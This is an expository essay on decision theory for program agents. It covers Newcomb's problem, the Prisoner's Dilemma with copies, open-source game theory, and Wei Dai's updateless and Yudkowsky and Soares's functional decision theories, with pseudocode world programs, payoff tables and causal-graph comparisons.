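# Decisions as Subroutines: Agents Whose Source Code Others Can Run and Read

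## Programs, predictors and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory asks which act an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent in the usual examples is a person, whose deliberation nobody else can repeat. But anyone who has the text of a computer program can read it, copy it, or run it to learn what it will do, perhaps well before its owner uses it. So by the time a program makes a choice, somebody may already have computed that choice and acted on the result. Most of the theory of such situations grew out of two puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, which are easier to follow with a little vocabulary from computing.

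### Programs and the functions they compute

A program is a finite list of instructions for a machine, and source code is the text in which a programmer writes them. The machine receives data (the input), follows the instructions and, if it stops, leaves a result (the output). *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein 1998) describes the standard mathematical model, the Turing machine, which has finitely many internal states and an endless tape. At each step it reads one symbol on the tape, writes a symbol in its place and moves one cell left or right, and a fixed table determines what it does next. Mathematicians have proposed many other definitions of computation and shown them all to be equivalent, so the choice of programming language matters little here.

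Two short programs, each of which takes a whole number n, show the difference between a program and what it computes.

```
Program A:   return n + n

Program B:   total = 0
             while n is not 0:
                 total = total + 2
                 n = n - 1
             return total
```

On input 3, program A adds once and returns 6. Program B counts 2, 4, 6 and also returns 6. A function pairs each input with one output, and the two programs give the same output for every n from zero upwards, so they compute the same function on those inputs. Their code has almost nothing in common, though, and B takes much longer on large numbers.

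The two programs behave differently on input −1. Program A returns −2, while Program B keeps subtracting one, never reaches zero and so never halts. This fault is easy to see, but no general test for halting exists. Rubinstein sketches the reason. Anyone who had such a test could build a machine that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the test would be wrong.

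Anyone who wants programs to play games has to deal with programs that may never produce a usable answer. Rubinstein assigns each player a default action if the machine never produces one. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, limits the time or the number of steps. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses a programming language without loops, in which every program halts.

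When the program is an agent, its input is what the agent observes and its output is the act. The function from observations to acts is the agent's policy, and many source codes can share one policy. Knowing the policy is enough to forecast the agent's act. Tennenholtz builds on a point he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. Comparing two agents letter by letter requires their source code, and it can find differences between agents that behave identically.

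### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, putting the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is very reliable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

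| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick was interested in a clash between two principles that normally agree, dominance and maximizing expected payoff. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, so two-boxing dominates. But nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, which suggests that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff.

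Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor predicts the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mental model, notes on scratch paper, or a computer simulation. These all sound like science fiction when the agent is human, but simulating a deterministic program is routine. The predictor runs the agent's source code on the input the agent will receive and reads the output.

### Two rules for choosing

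An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The utility U(x) of an outcome x is a number for how much the agent values it. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about which probabilities to use.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act a with the highest Σₓ P(x | a) U(x).
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act a with the highest Σₓ P(x | do(a)) U(x).

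P(x | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, or how likely x is once one learns that the agent does a. P(x | do(a)) is how likely x is if something sets the act to a and interferes with nothing else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" operator, which works on a causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition is a cause of both the prediction and the act. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff. To carry out do(one-box), one replaces the rule that computes the act with the value "one-box" and recomputes everything that depends on the act, which is only the payoff. The disposition, the prediction and the contents keep their values, much as the earlier lines of a program do not run again when a programmer pauses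 it, overwrites one variable and lets it continue.

Suppose 1,000 agents face the boxes, 500 disposed to take one and 500 to take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group. Conditioning on one-boxing means looking only at the 500 one-boxers. Of these, 495 find a full box, and their average payoff is $990,000. Only 5 of the 500 two-boxers find a full box, and their average payoff is $11,000. EDT recommends one-boxing because its average payoff is higher.

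The do-operator keeps all 1,000 agents in the calculation and changes only what they take. The opaque box is full for 495 one-boxers and 5 two-boxers, which is half of the agents. If every agent took one box, the average payoff would be $500,000. If every agent took both, it would be $501,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing. The recommendation is the same for any probability p that the box is full, because the expected payoff is $1,000,000p for one-boxing and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for two-boxing.

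According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished causal from evidential decision theory in 1978, developing a suggestion Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis. Causal theorists have since written their rule in several ways, some without a do-operator, and these versions give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

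The case for CDT starts from the fact that one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss is more likely to land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often. Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. EDT, applied in the plain way, recommends not smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Most people find that absurd, since smoking doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, and causal theorists add that giving up the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is the same mistake.

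Some evidential theorists dispute the charge. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that agents who reflect on their own beliefs and desires already have the evidence that the act would otherwise provide. Once they know what inclines them to smoke, smoking gives them no further evidence about whether they have the lesion. But the same reasoning leads EDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem, so it defends the theory in the smoking case by giving up one-boxing, its distinctive answer.

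One-boxers object to CDT on the grounds that they end up richer than two-boxers. Causal theorists agree that they do, but say that the predictor rewards an irrational disposition and that two-boxers make the best of the poorer situation they face. They can also grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor looks, while holding that the act itself is still irrational, even when the predictor never errs. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to evaluate the act, with the boxes already in place, or the way of deciding that led the predictor to fill them as it did. These seem easy enough to separate for human beings, but it is harder with a program, whose act is just what its source code outputs on the input it receives.

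### The Prisoner's Dilemma, with a stranger and with a copy

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defection therefore dominates, but two players who both act on this get 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Grim (1997) gives the general conditions. From highest to lowest, the payoffs must be the temptation (here 5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). The reward must also exceed the average of the temptation and the sucker's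 payoff. Here that average is 2.5, so in repeated play two players would do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

The other player could be an exact copy, running the same source code on the same input in another room. Neither copy can affect the other, but a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so both cooperate or both defect, which rules out the other two cells of the table. The argument for cooperating in this case predates talk of source code. Howard traces it to Anatol Rapoport in 1966 and compares the players to two good students who work on the same sum and are bound to reach the same answer.

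EDT recommends cooperating with the copy. Given that the agent cooperates, the copy is certain to cooperate too, and the agent's payoff is 3; given that the agent defects, its payoff is 1. CDT recommends defection because the do-operator holds fixed the probability q that the copy cooperates. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3q, while defecting has 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1, which is larger for every q. Two copies that follow CDT therefore get 1 each. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's act in place of the opaque box.

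Howard found a version that does not require a twin. A fast program has time to compute what a slow program will do against it, and then makes the same move. With the payoffs above, the slow program gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The fast program acts as Newcomb's predictor, and the only special equipment it needs is a faster computer.

### How players became programs

Game theorists came to programs because their theory assumed that players know each other to be rational without specifying exactly what that knowledge contains. Binmore examined foundational problems of this kind in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), and the second part of the essay, a year later, explored modelling rational players as computing machines. Howard credits him with the image of players wearing their Gödel numbers, numerical codes for their programs, on their foreheads. Robert Axelrod had already run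 tournaments in which programs played the repeated game, but they recognised one another only as individuals with a record of past moves. Howard let each program read its opponent's text, and printed a BASIC program that recognises its own listing, so that a player could cooperate with its copies and defect against everyone else. As his paper went to press, he learned that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Rubinstein restated the idea for Turing machines in his 1998 book. In 2004 Tennenholtz extended it to games in general, using the name "program equilibrium" for a set of programs where no player gains by being the only one to switch. The field is now called "open-source game theory", a term that *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) credits to Critch and colleagues.

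In decision theory the move came later and from outside the main journals. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) discussed cooperation between similar agents and posed a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum, then argued over these cases in terms of code. Wei Dai in 2009 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2010 proposed theories in which an agent chooses the output of a computation, wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky and Soares list all three writers among the forerunners of their functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere at once. In an undated LessWrong thread, *reformalizing pd*, one participant asked whether two programs that read each other's source could get stuck in a halting problem. The reply was that they could not, because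 each action depends on the other program's code and the code depends on nothing. The thread then discussed a program that compiles and runs its opponent's code, using its own source as the input.

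## The decision as a subroutine that the world calls

When a predictor runs an agent's source code, the same computation runs at least twice, once to predict the choice and once to make it. Programmers handle this repetition with a subroutine, a piece of code that other parts of a program can call. The caller passes in an input and gets back an output, which is always the same for the same input if the subroutine is deterministic. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 LessWrong post, Wei Dai modelled the agent's decision as a subroutine and the rest of the world as a program that calls it.

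### Dai's model step by step

Dai calls the agent's source code S. S takes an input X, a string of bits holding all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, the decision. The agent has access to S, but "run S" doesn't answer how it should decide, because Dai wants to know what S should be. He asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

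The most immediate consequence is that every program that calls S on X receives Y. An agent that knows something about such a program, P, can trace the difference through the rest of P's run. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, so that preferences about the world become preferences about how P runs. The agent decides as follows:

1. It receives the input X.
2. It finds every place where P calls S on X.
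3. For each possible output Y, it works out how P would run if those calls returned Y.
4. It returns the output whose run it prefers.

If the agent simply ran P in the third step, P would call S, S would run P again, and neither would ever finish. The easiest way to avoid this is to replace each call to S with the candidate output and run the resulting program. All the calls go to the same subroutine with the same input, so the agent has to replace them all with the same candidate output.

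Dai's full version allows for ignorance. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it has a list of candidates P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, with a utility function over the ways in which all of them might run. It may also be unable to work out how a program would run, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a formula. If E is one possible history of all the programs, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history should the agent return Y on input X, the agent picks the Y with the highest

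EU(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E).

This has the same form as the formulas for EDT and CDT, with M in place of P(x | a) or P(x | do(a)). The theory therefore differs from them only in M, and Dai left open how to handle mathematical uncertainty. Short examples don't require M, because anyone can run the program and see the result.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy as programs

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes a few lines.

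```
Newcomb:   prediction = S("boxes")
           if prediction is "one-box":  opaque = 1000000
           otherwise:                   opaque = 0
           choice = S("boxes")
           if choice is "one-box":      return opaque
           otherwise:                   return opaque + 1000
```

S only ever receives one input here, so there are just two policies to try.

| S("boxes") returns | Prediction | Opaque box | Program returns |
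|---|---|---|---|
| "one-box" | "one-box" | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| "two-box" | "two-box" | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent returns "one-box". The usual payoff table for the problem has two more cells, worth $1,001,000 and $0, but no choice of S produces them. The dominance argument for two-boxing holds the contents of the box fixed and compares outcomes within a column of that table, so every comparison uses one of those two cells. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, gave an even shorter program for the problem in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010).

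The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy is shorter still. The function payoff looks up the first player's score in the table used earlier.

```
Copy:      mine  = S("dilemma")
           other = S("dilemma")
           return payoff(mine, other)
```

If S returns "cooperate", the program returns 3, and if S returns "defect", it returns 1. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it gives no weight to the other player's score. Against a stranger who runs an unrelated program T, the second line becomes other = T("dilemma"). T's output stays the same whatever S returns, and defecting scores 1 or 2 points more, so Dai's agent defects.

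The two programs have the same structure, as *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) would suggest. Lewis described predicting a choice by putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and seeing what it does. He called such simulation the predictive process "par excellence". A fellow prisoner is a rough replica. Lewis also noted that the prediction could come during or after the choice without changing the problem, provided the choice does not affect the prediction. In the Newcomb program, both policies earn the same as before if the line that computes the choice is moved to the top.

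### A predictor slightly better than a coin

Few predictors are perfect. Suppose this one calls S with probability q and otherwise tosses a fair coin, predicting "one-box" on heads and "two-box" on tails. It is always right when it calls S and right half the time when it tosses the coin, so its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

If S returns "one-box", the opaque box is full whenever the prediction is right, and the expected payoff is

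1,000,000 × (1 + q)/2.

If S returns "two-box", the opaque box is full only when the prediction is wrong, and the expected payoff is

1,000,000 × (1 − q)/2 + 1,000.

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves 1,000,000q − 1,000, so one-boxing is better exactly when q exceeds 0.001. A predictor with q = 0.001 is right 50.05% of the time. The 99% predictor of the standard story has q = 0.98, and the formulas give $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same averages as in the EDT calculation.

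Lewis had found the same threshold. He defined r as the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and showed that the two conceptions of rationality disagree once the agent's estimate of the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. This is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. Lewis derived the threshold by comparing evidential expected values, but he himself would have taken the thousand however reliable the predictor was.

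The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the thousand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs are closer together, so the threshold is higher. If the other player copies S with probability q and otherwise cooperates or defects on a coin toss, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q + 1.5(1 − q), and defecting has q + 3(1 − q). Cooperation is better only when q exceeds 3/7, which means the other player must match the agent's move more than about 71% of the time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses an opponent who matches the agent's move 80% of the time. With the payoffs used here, cooperating with that opponent has an expected payoff of 2.4, and defecting has 1.8.

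A predictor's accuracy alone doesn't tell us which program to write. A predictor might ignore the agent's code, guess from the programmer's home country, and still be right about 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers. Someone who goes by those frequencies expects $600,000 from one-boxing and $401,000 from two-boxing. But the world program for this predictor calls S only once, at the moment of choice, so the contents of the box are the same for either output and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. Dai's agent therefore two-boxes. It one-boxes against a predictor that runs its code 2% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, even though that predictor is right only 51% of the time.

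### Choosing without updating

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100, and the coin has landed heads.

An agent that updates on the coin in the ordinary way ignores the tails case, which didn't happen, and keeps its money. Dai's agent looks for calls to S on the input "heads" and finds one in the heads run, where Omega asks for the money, and another in the tails run, where Omega makes its prediction. If the prediction is perfect, paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so the agent pays. Dai left the code of Omega's prediction function open, since the agent would have to read it to judge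 its accuracy. If Omega calls S with probability q and tosses a coin otherwise, paying is better when 10,000q > 100, or q > 0.01.

Dai's approach later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent never updates the weights it gives to the programs. If a program doesn't call S on the present input, and nothing else in it depends on the answer, it adds the same amount to the score of every output, so the agent can ignore it.

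Ordinary learning still takes place when a problem requires it. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far as input and has to state the probability of red. The outputs with the best average score are the proportions of red balls left in the urn, 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, which are also the answers that Bayesian updating gives.

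### From one output to a whole policy

In Dai's first description, the agent chooses an output for the one input it has received. He later found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing if they pick the same one.

```
Labels:    first  = S(1)
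           second = S(2)
           if first and second differ:  return 20
           otherwise:                   return 0
```

The copy with label 1 has to work out what S(1) = A implies about S(2). If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and either choice earns nothing, which can't be right. If it instead implies S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, both choices appear to earn $10, and the copy may as well pick A. But the copy with label 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so neither gets any money. The problem arises because S(1) and S(2) are calls on different inputs, so the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs doesn't connect them.

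Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a function from inputs to outputs before it considers its own input. The agent compares all such functions (here there are four), picks the best one, and then looks up the output that function assigns to the input it received. He called this version UDT1.1 and the old one UDT1.

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
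| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Since the copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way, for instance by taking the one listed first. Copy 1 then outputs A and copy 2 outputs B. In McAllister's notation, M(X, Y, E) becomes M(f, E), where f is a whole policy. The agent can do the entire calculation before any input arrives.

Adjusting UDT1's mathematical intuition, M, could make the copies choose correctly, but whoever wrote that M would have to solve the problem first and build in the solution. The formula allows an M that leads copy 1 to expect B from the other copy whatever copy 1 does, and leads copy 2 to expect A. Copy 1 would then choose A, copy 2 would choose B, and each would get $10. UDT1.1 instead finds the solution by searching.

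Soares and Fallenstein call this general method policy selection and illustrate it with blackmail. A researcher can predict an agent perfectly from its source code and has built a virus. Once deployed, the virus will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher deploys it only after predicting that the agent will pay.

```
Blackmail: if S("virus deployed") is "refuse":  return 0
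           if S("virus deployed") is "pay":     return -100 million
           otherwise:                           return -150 million
```

The first line is the researcher's prediction, and the agent chooses only if the program goes past it. The policy of paying returns −$100 million, and the policy of refusing returns $0. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million, and the researcher can foresee this. Under the policy of refusing, only the researcher calls S on "virus deployed", but that call still determines the agent's payoff. If the researcher deployed the virus regardless of the prediction, the first line would disappear and paying would be the better policy.

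Proponents of policy selection argue that it can't do worse than choosing after each observation, because a policy can give a different response to each observation and so can reproduce anything the other method would do. The claim is about the average payoff, calculated before the problem begins. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls this the ex ante perspective, from which one-boxing is optimal, and cites earlier work on it by David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham. Causal theorists can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it settles what to do now, because an agent that pays Omega when the coin lands heads loses $100 and knows it will get nothing in return.

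### Changing the policy or overwriting its output

If the world program is known and always halts, UDT1.1 needs no probabilities beyond the ones that the program itself contains. Let Env be a program that receives a policy π, calls it wherever the problem requires, and returns a utility. The agent then looks for

π* = argmax_π Env(π),

the policy for which Env returns the highest value. It runs Env once for each policy and keeps the best. There is no need for a do-operator or for a special account of how the agent's choice is connected to the prediction, since the connection consists in Env calling the same π twice.

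*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for agents that learn by trial and reward. The agent keeps a finite set of candidate policies, some of which may choose actions at random, and scores each by its expected reward in the worst environment that it considers possible. It samples an action from the best policy and passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so the reward in a Newcomb-like problem can depend on both. Unlike Dai's agent, this one updates its beliefs after each observation.

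The do-operator of CDT also has a simple counterpart in code. One adds a line to the Newcomb program just after the agent's choice.

```
           choice = S("boxes")
           choice = "two-box"
```

The second line overwrites the output of S while the program is running. If S returns "one-box", the predictor fills the opaque box, the second line changes the choice to two-boxing, and the program returns $1,001,000. In a world where this can happen, CDT is right to recommend taking both boxes. For example, a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the agent's hardware at the last moment, which the predictor couldn't have foreseen. On this view, the two sides disagree about what the agent can change. In Env(π), the agent can change the policy before the program starts, while CDT evaluates the choice as though something could alter it while the program is running.

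The overwriting has to come from something outside S, such as a cosmic ray, and the program can't decide to produce the same effect itself. If the agent's code contains an instruction to one-box until the boxes are in place and then take both, a predictor that runs the code on the same input also runs that instruction and leaves the opaque box empty.

Causal theorists need not accept this account of their view. They can say that an intervention is a device for separating what an act brings about from what was already settled, not a physical event. They can even write their view as a world program. Let S₀ be the code that the agent in fact has, and let the predictor's line call S₀ instead of S. As long as S is S₀, the program runs as before. But when the agent considers another policy, only the line with its own choice changes. The prediction stays fixed, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more than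 one-boxing.

We can't tell which version is correct by watching the program run, because the two versions differ only in what they return for policies the agent doesn't have. Writing S in both places assumes that the prediction would have been different if the choice had been. This assumption seems natural for a predictor who runs the agent's code, but it is written into the world program before the search begins, so the search can't justify it.

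### What the agent has to be given

In all of these examples, the world program is given and is a few lines long. Nobody has such a program for the physical universe, and Dai considered how to faithfully translate our preferences about the universe into preferences about a program a major open problem. McAllister points out that the agent doesn't strictly need the full text of P, just enough knowledge to assign probabilities to P's possible histories for each way the agent might respond.

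The agent must also know where the calls are. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* observed that when the calls are easy to identify, the agent can replace them with a constant, run the program and keep the constant that gives the highest value. Slepnev, who wrote the post, conceded that his much more elaborate method, a search for mathematical proofs about the world program, added little in such cases. But a program describing the real world would not have its calls marked. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code, and Soares and Fallenstein say that finding every copy is "no easy feat".

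The search over policies can also be very large. With two possible acts and n possible inputs, there are 2ⁿ policies. Ten inputs give 1,024 policies, which a computer can check easily. But a 20-bit input can take 1,048,576 values, and the number of policies then has more than 315,000 digits. UDT1 would compare only the two possible outputs for the input it received. For simplicity, Dai described his algorithm as a brute-force search, but he expected a practical version to use a cleverer method.

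Some difficulties would remain even with more computing power. In a list of open problems posted under *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), cousin_it included a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Thirteen years later, Dai wrote that he still considered the problem unsolved. UDT1.1 sets aside its observations before choosing a policy, but not what it learns by calculating. With enough computing power, it will simulate the predictor, learn the prediction, and conclude that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction is. A weak predictor can work out by general reasoning, without simulating anything, that UDT1.1 will two-box, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The obvious remedy would be an agent that also doesn't update on the results of its own calculations, but Dai said that nobody yet knew how to build one without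 running into other problems.

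## How a choice can matter where it has no effects

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's code and fills the boxes before the agent chooses, so the choice cannot change the prediction afterwards. Yet if the world program calls S for both the choice and the prediction, a different choice comes with a different prediction. That doesn't happen if the predictor calls the fixed code S₀ instead. The dispute is over whether the choice influences the prediction. Philosophers often represent this dispute with causal graphs, in which nodes stand for variables and an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it helps determine.

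### Two graphs of Newcomb's problem

In CDT's causal graph, arrows lead from the agent's disposition to the act and the prediction, and from each of those to the payoff. No path leads from the act to the prediction, so in this model the act does not affect the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different graph for functional decision theory (FDT). They replace the disposition with a node for the output of the agent's decision function, and the act and the prediction are both children of that node. The other arrows stay the same. Both graphs explain why the act and the prediction agree, but the two theories intervene on different nodes.

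Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that the agent in fact takes both boxes. The table shows what each intervention changes.

| Node | In fact | do(act = one-box) | do(function's output = one-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition, or function's output | two-box | two-box | one-box |
| Prediction | two-box | two-box | one-box |
| Opaque box | empty | empty | full |
| Act | two-box | one-box | one-box |
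| Payoff | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Intervening on the act doesn't change the prediction or the contents of the box, so one-boxing appears to cost the agent $1,000. But if we intervene on the function's output instead, everything that depends on it changes, including the prediction and the box's contents.

A perfect predictor makes a mistake under the intervention on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the basic flaw in CDT, because its agents imagine that reliable predictors fail exactly when the agents themselves choose. Causal theorists see no flaw, because they use the intervention only to isolate the act's own effects.

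### The rule and its forerunner

In matching notation, with V for the payoff, E for its expected value and x for what the agent observes, the two rules are:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

P is the agent's probabilities. For CDT, G is a graph of causes. For FDT, it also shows how other things depend on the outputs of mathematical functions. The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice in the second rule. On the left, it is the act the agent chooses. In quotation marks, it is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of the same function. This self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a variable for the output without knowing its value.

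Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the rule as a weighted sum,

U(a) = Σ_s P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) u(o[a, s]),

where s is a state of the world and o[a, s] is the outcome of doing a in that state. They sum up the difference from CDT in a slogan, "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The paper appeared in a philosophy journal three years later as Levinstein and Soares (2020).

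FDT also uses observations differently from CDT, which conditions on what the agent has seen. FDT uses the observation to pick the node, so an agent that sees x intervenes on its function's output for input x. This difference matters in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, will leave the $1,000 in the first. An agent that follows CDT or EDT and sees the million takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The FDT agent compares the outputs its function could return on the input "full". If the output is "one-box", the agent usually finds a full box and averages $990,010, assuming it takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. If the output is "two-box", it averages $11,000. The FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000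 even when it sees that the second box is full.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in Dai's UDT1.1, though they use the simpler rule in their paper. The idea of intervening on a computation's output goes back to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he told readers to choose as though they controlled the output of the computation they implement, including the output of every other instance and simulation of it. The agent draws a causal graph with nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. It takes the starting state of its own computation as given, so the causes of that state no longer affect the calculation, and then intervenes on the output. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) develops this idea at length and applies it to Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

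### Subjunctive dependence and common causes

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. Their example is a pair of calculators computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other.

Two calculators can show the same sum without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, but one built by aliens on the far side of the universe would show the same sum without any shared history. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, a different output would have led to a different note. A coincidence involves neither kind of dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed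 the one in Tokyo.

The smoking lesion is a harder test, because the act and the bad outcome have a common cause. Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that its probabilities can be identical to those in Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the disposition to two-box, smoking in place of two-boxing, and cancer in place of the prediction. EDT and CDT each treat the two problems alike, and Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent can't both one-box and smoke. An FDT agent does both, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision function but the cancer doesn't, so FDT's graph of the smoking lesion has no arrow from the function to the cancer.

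Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking case. Yudkowsky answered with a test that uses CDT's own standards, and he replaced smoking with chewing gum so that real medical knowledge would not interfere. In his example, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. A CDT agent that can bind itself before the predictor looks will commit to one-boxing, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. It has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, since no commitment can change its genes.

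This shows that the two problems differ. But causal theorists already grant that committing early is rational, and they still recommend that an agent that made no commitment take both boxes.

Eells's point about agents who know their own desires is also a problem for the lesion case. To get around it, Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that the agent doesn't know its own utility function. It could then be running either of two decision functions, one for people with the lesion and one for people without it. If p is the probability of having the lesion, smoking is better by p × $1,000, because the choice made by the function for people with the lesion takes effect only if the agent has the lesion. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* concedes that TDT as formulated doesn't cover an agent that can't observe its own utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem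 "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

They prefer a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised, in which a correlation with the agent's act persists even if the agent knows itself perfectly. A house may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether it does and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

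- the house has no termites, and the owner will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and the owner will refuse.

Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But payers have termites as often as refusers do. If one house in ten is infested, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000. An FDT agent reasons that its decision function affects when the letter arrives but not the probability of termites, so it refuses. CDT also refuses, since paying can't remove termites.

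### Adding a node for how each variable is set

In both graphs of Newcomb's problem, the top node explains the correlation between act and prediction and is also a possible place to intervene. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two roles more systematically. It gives every variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision D is the agent's decision rule, or policy, written D̃. The prediction P has a mechanism P̃, and an arrow runs from D̃ to P̃ because the predictor's forecasts depend on the agent's rule.

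The theories then differ in what they do to this one graph when they calculate the expected utility U.

- EDT conditions on the decision: E[U | D = d, observations]. The decision is evidence about the rule, which is evidence about the prediction.
- CDT intervenes on the decision: E[U | do(D = d), observations]. This cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the decision gives no information about the rule.
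- FDT intervenes on the rule: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. The change reaches the payoff through the decision and through the prediction.

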